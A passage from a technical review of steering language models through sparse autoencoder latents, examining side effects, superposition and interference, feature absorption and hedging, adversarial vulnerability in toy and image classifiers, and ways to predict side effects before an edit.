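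Gains and losses can also cancel out. If an edit makes a model lose 50 correct answers and gain 50 new ones, its accuracy stays the same even though the outcome changed on 100 questions. A single accuracy figure can similarly hide a bias like Phi-3 Mini's preference for option C. A model that always answers C is right only when C is correct, so breaking the score down by correct option would reveal the bias.

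Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes that leave the model's first choice the same. If an edit reduces the probability of the right answer from 90% to 45% and spreads the rest evenly over three other options, the model still gets the question right. The developer should therefore compare the original and edited models' answers and probabilities on each question.

### Comparing steering with simpler methods

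*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering vectors consistently reduced model performance, often by a lot, in several studies by its contributors. It adds that many steering papers either don't measure this loss or measure it in ways that make it look smaller, and recommends testing steered models on small versions of popular benchmarks.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared several kinds of edit on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. They edited sparse autoencoder latents and the directions found by probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept. They also tested two "lens" methods, which describe an activation by the output tokens it makes more likely. The baselines were ordinary prompts and steering vectors.

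Each edit was scored on whether the intended topic appeared in the output and whether the text remained coherent, meaning grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Another language model judged coherence, and its scores were checked against human ratings and a grammar checker.

Some prompts make this test unfair. If the prompt is a calculus problem, an edit that makes the model mention unicorns has to spoil the answer. So Bhalla and colleagues wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", which the model could sensibly complete with any of many different topics. They intended this as an easy test that would show the methods at their best.

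Even so, the edits often made the text less coherent, and plain prompting did better. Success also varied across features and models. The lens methods were better than autoencoders and probes at inserting simple, concrete topics. However, these experiments left out the autoencoder's error term, so poor reconstruction may have caused some of the lost coherence.

### Scoring the intended change separately from everything else

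More recent benchmarks try to measure side effects as part of the evaluation. *SteeringControl* (2025) divides behaviours into primary ones, which the experimenter steers, and secondary ones, which the experimenter only measures. For example, the experimenter might steer against hallucination (making things up) and check whether other behaviours change. Steering several behaviours in turn and scoring all of them each time would give a table much like the Gram matrix, with intended effects on the diagonal and side effects off it. But the entries would measure changes in behaviour, so a large off-diagonal entry would not necessarily mean that two feature directions overlap.

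*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026) separates efficacy (whether the edit changes the target) from specificity (whether it changes only the target). It divides specificity into three tests. In an example about refusal, the general test is whether the model keeps its unrelated abilities, the control test is whether it still refuses harmful requests, and the robustness test is whether it remains safe when someone tries to trick it.

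The developer could use the same scheme for her French latent. She would measure efficacy as the drop in unwanted French. She could use mathematics problems for the general test, and for the control test she could check that the model still understands questions in French and translates into French on request. For robustness, she could repeat the control test with slang, spelling mistakes and text that mixes languages. An edit could easily pass the mathematics test but fail the control and robustness tests, which depend on features much closer to the one she is editing.

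### Do overlapping latents with unrelated meanings affect each other?

The experiments so far measured changes in behaviour. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) also measured the overlap between the latents involved, to test whether steering one latent makes the model express another with an unrelated meaning but an overlapping direction.

One study used two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, with autoencoders of 32,768 latents for the main parts of every layer. It measured the overlap between two latents as the cosine between their decoder directions. To measure similarity of meaning, it used a language model to write a short description of each latent, then took the cosine between vector representations of the descriptions. It grouped latents with similar descriptions and paired each target with latents from other groups. It repeated the analysis with four increasingly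 strict cutoffs for counting two meanings as unrelated.

The experiment used 180 target latents and about 2,700 latents to steer in Pythia-70M, and 480 target latents and about 7,200 latents to steer in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues sorted the pairs into five bands of overlap, from 0–0.1 up to 0.4–1. High overlaps are unusual; in one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% of all pairs were below 0.1.

For each target they collected the set $T$ of tokens on which it fires most strongly, and used unfinished sentences that could naturally end with such a token. If $p_t$ is the model's probability for token $t$ and $E_t$ is the vector that the model uses to represent that token, their main measure is

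$$c = \sum_t p_t \max_{s \in T} \cos(E_t, E_s).$$

The first measure, $c$, is high when the model expects tokens that resemble the target's. Its relative change after steering was reported. A second measure is the total probability of the tokens in $T$.

Gong and colleagues found that steering an unrelated latent moved the output towards the target, and that the effect was stronger when the two overlapped more. They compared this with steering random latents and with steering the target itself. Overlap still predicted the effect in regressions that controlled for similarity of meaning and layer type. In one Pythia-70M example, they steered a latent for certain surnames while the model completed "In the next week, we will go to". The probability of "Berlin" rose by 2.5 percentage points and that of "London" by 1.2.

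The overlap formula predicts an effect like this regardless of what the two latents mean. The experiment adds evidence that some of the change in the readout carries through the rest of the network to the output.

Effects in GPT-2 small were about a hundred times smaller than in Pythia-70M on the main measure. The difference narrowed to about tenfold when Gong and colleagues first removed targets that barely responded to their own direction. Effects in Gemma 2 2B fell between those of the two smaller models, although it has more layers than either, so depth alone can't explain why GPT-2 small is so resistant.

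On the second measure, the pairs with the highest overlap showed relative increases of roughly a hundredfold in all three models. A hundredfold increase can be small in absolute terms, such as a rise from 0.01% to 1%, and it has to start from less than 1% because probabilities can't exceed 1. A few such cases can dominate an average of relative changes.

The design also makes the effects look larger than they would be in ordinary use. For each sentence, Gong and colleagues tried strengths between −20 and 20 and kept the one that moved the output most towards the target. The results show how far an edit can push another latent when someone chooses the strength for that purpose. The developer would choose one strength for her own reasons, so she should expect smaller effects.

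Some of the results don't fit a simple account based on overlap. When Gong and colleagues built steering vectors from the model's gradients instead of decoder directions, the effects were about ten times larger but no longer depended much on overlap. The target's own gradient vector even worked less well than those of the unrelated latents. A strong push can apparently favour the target's tokens for reasons other than overlap.

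The main measure can also be misleading. In one example, GPT-2 small was steered towards a latent for expressions of sadness on the sentence "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly". Steering raised the probabilities of "grateful", "blessed" and "excited", and lowered those of "bad" and "guilty". The model's words for happy and sad emotions may have similar vectors, so a shift towards happiness can still count as a move towards sadness.

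### Were the meanings really unrelated?

Two latents may overlap because their meanings are connected in a way that their descriptions miss. Steering one should then affect the other, and that effect would not be interference. Gong and colleagues checked for this by asking two language models to look for indirect connections in 459,229 pairs with high overlap and dissimilar descriptions. At least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of the pairs. For example, an economist named Card connects a latent for playing cards with one for economic studies.

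In a second check, a language model compared each of 3,800 high-overlap feature pairs with a low-overlap pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar, and judged which pair was more closely related. It chose the high-overlap pair 64.3% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Most of the pairs do seem unrelated, but overlap partly reflects a connection that the descriptions don't capture.

The latents also may not correspond to features at all. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which autoencoders whose directions were kept close to their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An overlap between two decoder directions is therefore weaker evidence of interference than an overlap between two features that the model is known to use.

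### Does the same interference appear in other models?

Gong and colleagues found many pairs of latents that overlapped in both small models. To test whether text associated with one latent of such a pair would also make larger models more likely to predict the other latent's words, they added short fragments of this text to prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. They counted how often words of the target type rose into the model's 30 most likely next tokens.

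The table shows the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between text from latents with high overlap and random text. A dagger marks differences that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Target words | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | +2.5† | +2.1† | +3.7† |
| Numbers | +1.3† | +2.8† | +1.8† |
| Science | +2.1† | +0.3 | +6.0† |
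| People | +2.3† | +0.3 | +2.3† |
| Animals | +1.9† | +2.6† | +1.4† |
| Emotions | −1.4 | +0.4 | +4.5† |
| Colours | +1.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Time | −0.4 | +1.5† | −0.8 |

Fifteen of the 24 differences are significant, far more than chance would produce, so some effect carries over. But the average difference is only about 1.5 points, whereas text about locations themselves raised the success rate for locations in Llama 3.1 8B by 15.6 points over random text.

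The pattern was no more reliable in the two small models that the overlaps came from. Text from high-overlap latents did significantly better than random text in 8 of 16 comparisons and scored lower in 7. The test also gave some odd results, such as in Gemma 2 9B, where adding text about animals raised animal words 26.1% of the time, compared with 38.5% for random text.

In a summary for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, Gong and colleagues state that superposition in large language models "is NOT random". Their results support a weaker claim, that separately trained models share some of their interference. This would differ from the toy networks described earlier, where the interference weights of two training runs were unrelated. The shared interference could come from the statistics of similar training text, or from connections in meaning that the checks missed.

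Gong and colleagues also measured how much their edits damaged a model's general performance. They took 174 vectors that steered Llama 3.1 8B towards naming locations, cut their strength to a quarter, and tested the model with each one on 500 questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing sensible endings to short passages. The unsteered model scored 77.2%. Accuracy fell with 149 vectors and rose with 25, and the average loss was 2.77%.

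Some vectors lowered the benchmark score by less than 1%, or about five questions, and still changed what the model wrote. One raised the probability of "Paris" as the location of a small café to 13%, although "Paris" had not been among the three most likely words before. A developer who checked only the benchmark would conclude that the edit had done almost nothing.

### Removing knowledge and combining edits

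Unlearning means making a model lose some knowledge or ability, usually because it is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2024 work by Farrell and others in which editing latents removed knowledge of biology from a model. Gong and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, led by Khoriaty and Muhamed, as evidence that unlearning through latents has fewer side effects than fine-tuning the whole model. Editing latents can still do a good deal of harm, even if it does less than fine-tuning.

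When the edit subtracts a latent's contribution, the losses should be concentrated in subjects close to the one removed. For example, a latent for viruses may fire on text about vaccines as well as text about weapons. An evaluation of unlearning should therefore test neighbouring subjects and report those results separately from a general benchmark, where these subjects would make up only a small share of the questions.

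O'Brien and colleagues and Gong and colleagues each steered one latent at a time. Gong and colleagues think that steering several latents across several layers could produce stronger effects that are harder to notice. The cross term in the earlier expansion is one reason the effect of two edits together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Measuring that term requires four versions of the model: unedited, with only the first edit, with only the second, and with both.

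Suppose that a model scores 70% on a benchmark without edits, 68% with one edit, 67% with another, and 55% with both. Separately, the edits lower the score by 2 and 3 points, so if their effects simply added up, the model would score 65% with both. The other 10 points of the drop come from combining them. The strength of each edit has to stay the same throughout, because retuning the strengths for the combined edit would mix the effect of combining the edits with the effect of changing their strengths.

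### The measurements compared

The last column of the table matters most for interference. When an edit changes an unrelated behaviour, overlapping directions are only one possible cause, and a study that measured only behaviour can't show whether they were responsible. A further step would be to measure the disturbance in other latents before looking at behaviour, which is closer to the approach of *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*.

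| Study | Model and edit | Intended effect | Side effect | Compared with | Overlap measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Phi-3 Mini, refusal latent clamped to 10 or 12 | Refusals of harmful prompts up 32 or 38 points | MMLU down 10 or 33 points | Prompting, attention steering, a philosophy latent | No, behaviour only |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet, latents related to social bias | Steering can produce the desired behaviour | Overall performance can fall | Unsteered model | No, behaviour only |
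| Bhalla and colleagues | Four models, several kinds of edit | Varies by feature and model | Text often less coherent | Prompting, steering vectors | No, behaviour only |
| Raedler and colleagues | Pretrained and fine-tuned models, steering against stereotypes | Works as expected in pretrained models | Mainly unrelated outputs suppressed in fine-tuned models | The two kinds of model with each other | No, behaviour only |
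| Gong and colleagues, steering | Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, one latent at strengths from −20 to 20 | Not the object of the test | Output shifts towards unrelated latents, more so at high overlap | Random latents, the target itself | Yes, between decoder directions |
| Gong and colleagues, transfer | Three larger models, text added to the prompt | Not the object of the test | Target words favoured by about 1.5 points on average | Random text | Only in the two small models |

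## Is superposition really the cause of the side effects?

Gong and colleagues measured the overlap between latents, but neither they nor the behavioural studies changed how much superposition a model had. To show that superposition causes side effects, researchers would have to vary how tightly a network's features are packed and see whether the side effects change. They have varied the packing mainly in small networks, and mostly to study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Adversarial examples aren't edits, but the same overlaps determine what both disturb.

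### Packing more classes into fewer dimensions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to classify lists of numbers. Each list is divided into $k$ groups, one for each class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers and computes a score for each class from them. When $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions $w_1, \dots, w_k$ have to overlap. Recomputing the sums after an attack shows whether it made the network misclassify the input or changed the correct class.

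To turn class $s$ into class $t$, an attacker has to raise the score of $t$ relative to that of $s$. The most effective change of a given length alters the inputs of each class $i$ in proportion to

$$w_i \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

If all the class directions are perpendicular, an attack from class $s$ to class $t$ alters the inputs of only those two classes. If the directions overlap, the attacker gains by altering the inputs of unrelated classes too. Suppose that class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't alter the inputs of a third class at (0.71, 0.71), because that direction overlaps equally with both. If the third class is at (0.71, −0.71) instead, the attack strongly lowers its inputs.

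A standard attack that follows the gradient of the loss produced almost exactly these changes. Their cosine with the predicted direction was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because in a linear network the gradient of the score difference is the predicted direction. The more informative experiment varied the packing. The table shows the percentage of inputs the network still classified correctly after an attack of fixed size.

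| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no attack that changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one. Accuracy fell steadily as more classes were packed into each dimension. The number of classes also increased, which makes any classification task harder, but this can't explain the whole pattern. Accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, but 11.1%, about the level of guessing, with eight classes in two dimensions.

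Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

They looked for the same pattern in image classifiers by compressing the activation vector to $m$ numbers just before the class scores. In one example, an attack that made a truck look like a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". For each attack, they compared its effect on the other classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 at $m = 2$ and 0.16 at $m = 10$.

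Some of this trend would appear in any such network, because in two dimensions, moving the vector from one class towards another largely determines the other scores. The correlation also concerns which classes an attack disturbs, so it is not evidence that overlap made the attack easier. Squeezing the features into fewer dimensions also made the classifier worse, with accuracy without an attack at 58.7% in two dimensions and 89.3% in ten.

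However, a wide network isn't necessarily safe. Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers with 384 dimensions and no bottleneck, using different amounts of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Their work may also explain why Gong and colleagues found shared interference in separately trained language models, while Olah and colleagues found none in separately trained toy models. When the inputs for different classes were independent, an attack designed for one network worked on another only 5% of the time. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the networks arranged their directions in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Features in real text are correlated, so two language models could well develop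 similar overlaps.

### Training networks to resist attacks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 versions of the toy model that copies 100 features through 20 dimensions. They varied the sparsity of the training data, because the model represents more features when they are sparser. Vulnerability to adversarial attack rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the model arranges its features in opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same rise with a different attack, but hesitated to speculate about the extent to which superposition causes adversarial examples in practice.

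Gorton and Lewis also ran the experiment in reverse. They trained models on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. The resulting models were more robust and represented fewer features per dimension. In one pair of models, the average overlap was about twice as large without adversarial training.

This reverse result is weaker evidence that interference is the cause. In a similar toy model, Elimadi used 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the strong ones 30 times as large. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at each of the four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

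Elimadi explains the effect by saying that adversarial training discards fragile features, which leaves fewer to pack into the same space. But the weak features would be fragile even without overlap. With these settings, an attack has a length of about 1, roughly five times the largest value a weak feature can take, so it can overwhelm the feature directly. Superposition may therefore fall as a by-product. The results also come from a single independent author, who chose the range of sparsity in which the effect appears.

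Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition in a real network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they know of no other explanation. But robust classifiers may have simpler activations that vary along fewer dimensions, which would make reconstruction easier however much the features overlap.

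A strong attack also raised the average number of active latents in the last stage of the classifier from 126 to 351. We would expect this if the attack exploited many overlaps at once, but an unusual input might activate more latents for other reasons.

### From attacks to edits

In a language model, overlap is unavoidable at least at the output. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B computes scores for over 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the tokens' directions can't all be perpendicular. Moving the vector along one token's direction must change the scores of others, as in the image classifiers.

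But an attacker can exploit overlaps in a way that an ordinary edit doesn't. Suppose that a feature overlaps by 0.02 with each of 1,000 others. Adding one unit of one of those features changes its readout by 0.02. An attacker who could spread a change of the same total length evenly over all 1,000, with the right signs, would change it by

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{1{,}000}} \times 0.02 \approx 0.63 .$$

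An attacker looks for the direction that does the most damage, while the developer chooses hers because it represents French. A network can therefore be highly vulnerable to attack even if most single edits have small side effects.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Their experiments make interference a credible cause of side effects in language models, but can't show how much of the side effects come from interference and how much from other possible causes.

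### When the latent is not the feature

An edit can have side effects because the edited latent mixes several features, even if the model keeps those features perfectly separate. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe one way this happens. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of various words and looked for latents that represent each letter.

In an autoencoder at layer 3, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

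Ablating latent 1085, the latent for "short", disrupted the model's answer about the word's first letter far more than ablating any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The latent had absorbed the first-letter feature, so ablating the latent to stop the model from using the word would also remove information about spelling.

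The autoencoder learns this arrangement because training rewards it for using few latents. The word "short" always starts with S, so one latent that contains both features can replace two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, where one feature was active only when another was. The latent for the narrower feature learned the sum of the two directions. If both parts have equal weight, the latent's direction overlaps by 0.71 with the broader feature's direction, although the two features don't overlap. A large overlap in a dictionary therefore doesn't prove that the model has any superposition. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of released ones.

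Splitting can instead leave an edit incomplete. In another autoencoder for the same model, one latent fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L", so removing one leaves half of the feature in place. If the developer's dictionary splits French into formal and informal French, she could turn down one latent and still get French answers. Increasing the edit's strength to compensate could create side effects of its own.

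An autoencoder can also have too few latents to give each feature its own. In that case, a latent tends to mix in correlated features, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an autoencoder with one latent on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 1 was active 25% of the time, and feature 2 was active in a fifth of those cases and never otherwise.

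We can estimate the mixture by ignoring the ReLU and letting the bias account for the averages. The direction that minimises squared error is then the one along which the data varies most. The table of variances and covariances is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1875 & 0.0375 \\ 0.0375 & 0.0475 \end{pmatrix},$$

and this direction contains about 0.25 units of feature 2 for each unit of feature 1. Chanin and colleagues measured a ratio of about one quarter. Steering with this latent would add about 0.24 units of feature 2 for every unit of the latent, in a space with 48 dimensions to spare.

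They call this hedging. They tested for it in language models by adding latents to trained autoencoders and measuring how much the old latents changed along the new directions. Hedging was much weaker in autoencoders with more latents, but even those with 65,536 had some. Absorption gets worse as the number of latents grows, so changing the size of the dictionary reduces one problem but worsens the other.

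The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only those weights, and just 30% of the latents had a match in another run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable latents carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. Each unstable latent has little effect, but several together can represent a small subspace that recurs across runs. The overlap between two such latents may only reflect how one autoencoder happened to divide that subspace.

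An experimenter can separate these problems from interference by changing the dictionary and leaving the model unchanged. Interference depends on the model's weights, so a side effect it causes should persist when the experimenter finds the feature's direction another way, such as with autoencoders of different sizes or a probe trained on labelled examples. If the side effect appears with only one latent, that latent is probably the cause. Persistence is weaker evidence for interference, because every autoencoder may absorb the same pair of features, and a probe can also confuse features that occur together.

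Projecting the affected feature out of the latent's direction, as in the "short" experiment, would remove the side effect whether the overlap came from the autoencoder or from the model, so it can't identify the source on its own. The firing pattern is more informative. With absorption, the broader feature is present whenever the narrower latent fires, but the broader feature's own latent doesn't fire. Interference between unrelated features wouldn't produce that pattern.

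### Edits outside the model's normal range

A large edit can also do damage by producing activations that never occur in ordinary text. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 4B by adding or subtracting, at every token, twice the highest strength that a latent reached in their data. They used such strong edits to make each latent's effect easy to recognise and were not testing for side effects. Subtracting twice the peak leaves the activation with a large negative amount of the latent, but latents are never negative on ordinary text.

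When an edit appears to change another latent, the change may be an error in the sparse autoencoder's output rather than a change in the model. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* gives two reasons why autoencoders describe steering vectors inaccurately. The vectors lie outside the range of inputs that an autoencoder was trained to reconstruct, and they can contain negative amounts of a feature, which its latents can't represent. An autoencoder might describe a heavily edited activation inaccurately for the same reasons.

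O'Brien and colleagues caused damage by amplifying a philosophy latent. The size of the edit could explain this damage, but the latent may also overlap with many other features.

Reversing the edit helps to separate the two explanations. If $y(\alpha)$ is the change in another feature after adding $\alpha$ units, we can split it into

$$\frac{y(\alpha) - y(-\alpha)}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{y(\alpha) + y(-\alpha)}{2}.$$

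Linear interference changes sign with the edit, so it appears only in the difference on the left, while general damage tends to be similar in both directions and appears mainly in the sum on the right. For example, if adding 5 units lowers a feature by 0.1 and subtracting 5 lowers it by 0.5, the part that changes sign is 0.2 and the part that doesn't is −0.3. The test works best for small edits, because thresholds can make interference asymmetric too.

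Adding a random direction of the same length is another useful control, but it doesn't remove interference. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction overlaps with a typical feature by about 0.02, roughly as much as two latents usually overlap. The experimenter should therefore compare how the two edits affect the edited latent's closest neighbours. If interference is responsible, these neighbours should change more when she adds the latent than when she adds the random direction. If the edit is too large, both additions should do about the same damage.

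### Features that depend on each other

Some features may change after an edit because they depend on the edited feature, as they should. If a later layer uses "this text is French" to decide that "le" is a likely next word, turning down the French feature should make "le" less likely. The model learned this connection because it improves predictions, and the connection would exist even if every feature had its own dimension. The developer may still consider the result an unwanted side effect, but reducing the overlap between features wouldn't prevent it.

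It isn't always clear which changes are legitimate. Turning down French, for example, might also make the model less likely to mention Paris. Some of the effects that Gong and colleagues measured may also come from real relationships between concepts, since some of their supposedly unrelated pairs had plausible indirect connections.

The timing of the change offers a clue. An overlap changes another feature's readout immediately, at the edited layer, while a learned dependence appears only after a later layer has computed it. An experimenter can therefore cancel the immediate change. If $d_j$ is the edited direction and $w_i$ is the affected feature's direction, both of length one, she can steer along

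$$v = d_j - (w_i \cdot d_j)\, w_i,$$

which is perpendicular to $w_i$. With an overlap of 0.3, the edited feature still receives 91% of the intended push, while the readout of feature $i$ at that layer doesn't change. If feature $i$ changes in later layers almost as much as before, its overlap with $d_j$ at the edited layer wasn't the main cause.

The remaining effect could come from a real connection or from interference weights later in the model. Removing the connection and measuring the loss, as in the small transformer, would help distinguish the two. An easier check is to compare ordinary texts that differ only in the edited feature. If Paris also becomes less likely when a text switches naturally from French to Italian, the edit may just be triggering an inference the model normally makes.

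### Compensation and spare copies

The observed side effects of an ablation also depend on how the rest of the model responds. Later layers may partly restore what the ablation removed, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose that one part of a model adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, and a later part adds 0.8 only when that contribution is missing. Ablating the first part then lowers the logit by 0.2 instead of 1. If the later part also raises the logits of other words when it switches on, those changes are side effects of the compensation.

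The information may also exist in more than one place. Chanin and colleagues could measure absorption only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model writes its answer, and ablating it at the original word has little effect. An experimenter who tested only later layers might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature. Split latents can hide a feature in the same way, since ablating one may have little effect while the other remains.

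An experimenter can detect compensation by running the ablated model twice, once normally and once with the later layers' contributions fixed at their values from the unedited run. If the ablation has a much larger effect with those contributions fixed, later layers were compensating for it. She can detect spare copies by removing the candidates separately and then together. Two ablations that lower accuracy by 1 point each but by 40 points together suggest that either copy is enough on its own.

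Both mechanisms can make interference look smaller than it is. Interference may disturb many features at the edited layer but barely change the output, because later layers correct the errors. An edit with no visible side effects is therefore not evidence that the features don't overlap.

### Overlap that helps the model

The explanations so far treat interference as noise that a network tolerates to represent more features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that this account is incomplete, because overlap between features that often occur together can reinforce them.

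In the simplest case, two features always have the same strength $f$ and share one dimension, where each has a direction of length $1/\sqrt{2}$. The activation is $\sqrt{2}\,f$, and reading either feature along its own direction gives exactly $f$. Half of that value comes from the feature itself and half from interference by the other feature, which makes up for the direction being shorter than 1.

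If someone then removes one of the two features, the other one's readout falls by half. Overlapping directions cause this side effect, but the overlap isn't a flaw in the representation. Removal makes the readout less accurate here, whereas in the earlier example with two active features 120 degrees apart, it made the remaining feature's readout more accurate because interference had been distorting it. An experimenter who knows the features' true strengths can use this difference to tell helpful overlap from harmful overlap.

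Prieto and colleagues looked for helpful overlap in a network trained to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Each true feature was the presence of one word from a 10,000-word vocabulary. When "Beatles" appeared alone, the network recovered almost nothing of it. In real passages, related words such as the band members' surnames supplied the missing signal, and the network recovered more than half of the variation. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that mentioned the Beatles.

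The same network used thresholds to avoid mistakes when the related words appeared without "Beatles". Helpful and harmful interference can therefore affect the same feature. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was good enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

This seems to conflict with Costa and Tolooshams, who found that training tends to separate latents that are active together. Stevinson and colleagues also found that pairs of classes that always occurred together became perpendicular. The difference probably comes from the task and the number of dimensions available. A classifier has to tell two such classes apart, so overlap between them causes errors, but overlap can help a network that only has to reconstruct both. Prieto and colleagues saw this helpful overlap mostly when dimensions were scarce or when weight decay favoured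 small weights. They studied simple autoencoders and haven't determined when a language model would use each arrangement.

Some features overlap because the things they represent are related, not because the network lacks space. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the position of one American city relative to another, and it learned to store each city's coordinates. Keeping only the dimensions that held the coordinates left accuracy at 93.2%, compared with 97.9% for the intact network, while removing them cut it to 22.4%. If someone editing the network treated "Seattle" as a feature and pushed the activation towards it, the readout for "Portland" would also rise, because the two cities are close together.

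### How much can we blame on superposition?

The harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" is still the clearest case of interference in a trained language model because it doesn't depend on an autoencoder, but it arose without any edit.

For edits, the strongest evidence is Gong and colleagues' finding that overlap predicts how strongly steering one latent affects another, even after controlling for similarity of meaning. Interference probably contributes to the side effects, then. But absorption and hedging also create overlaps between latents, and correlated features may overlap because the overlap helps the model, so the size of the effect is not an estimate of how much harm superposition does.

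The benchmark losses from steering refusal are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues measured only behaviour. Interference may have caused most of the loss or very little.

A more decisive experiment would train language models of several widths on artificial text with known features, then make the same edits along the true feature directions. This would avoid the errors of sparse autoencoders and directly vary how tightly the features are packed. The experimenter would also need to check that the wider models use their extra dimensions, since weight decay can leave them unused. Any side effects that remained once every feature had its own perpendicular direction would have to come from something other than superposition.

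## Can side effects be predicted before the edit is made?

The developer can forecast a side effect without knowing its cause, as long as she can measure something beforehand that tends to be larger for the edits that go wrong. Suppose her dictionary has several latents that fire on French text. She may want to rank them by risk so that she can steer with the one likely to disturb the model least. Or she may have already chosen a latent and want to forecast a particular side effect, such as whether the edit will make the model worse at Italian. A ranking by overall risk doesn't answer that question, because a low-risk latent can still have that side effect.

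The table lists six estimators, roughly in order of increasing compute. The latent to be edited, $j$, has decoder direction $d_j$, and the edit has strength $\alpha$. Another latent $i$ has decoder direction $d_i$, encoder direction $v_i$ and strength $z_i$. The set $N_K(j)$ contains the $K$ latents whose decoder directions have the largest absolute cosines with $d_j$. The matrix $W_U$ turns the final activation vector into logits, and $\phi_i(h)$ is the value of a later feature or latent.

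| Estimator | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder crowding | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in N_K(j)} \lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert$ | Decoder weights |
| Encoder–decoder product | $\alpha\,(v_i \cdot d_j)$ | Encoder and decoder weights |
| Direct logit effect | $\alpha\, W_U^{\top} d_j$ | Decoder weights and the model's output weights |
| Overlap weighted by activity | $(d_i \cdot d_j)\,(\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[z_i])$ | Latent strengths on sample text |
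| Gradient estimate | $\alpha\,\nabla\phi_i(h) \cdot d_j$ | Derivatives on sample inputs |
| Trial run | $\phi_i(h + \alpha d_j) - \phi_i(h)$ | A run of the edited model for each latent, strength and input |

### Decoder crowding

The overlap formula implies that adding $d_j$ changes the readouts of its closest neighbours most, so editing a latent with many close neighbours should disturb more readouts. With 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, comparing one latent with all the others takes about 150 million multiplications, which a modern computer can do easily.

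Neighbouring latents in real dictionaries are much closer together than random directions would be. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 latents associated with refusal in a dictionary of 65,536 for Gemma 2 2B. The average cosine between a latent and its 50 nearest neighbours was 0.32, compared with about 0.07 for random directions. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents for the same layer, the average was 0.19. The model is the same in both cases, so this measure of crowding isn't comparable between dictionaries of different sizes.

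Crowding also treats all neighbours alike. If the nearest neighbour of a latent for informal French is a latent for formal French, moving both may be what she wants. Taking absolute values discards the sign of each overlap, which determines whether a neighbour rises or falls.

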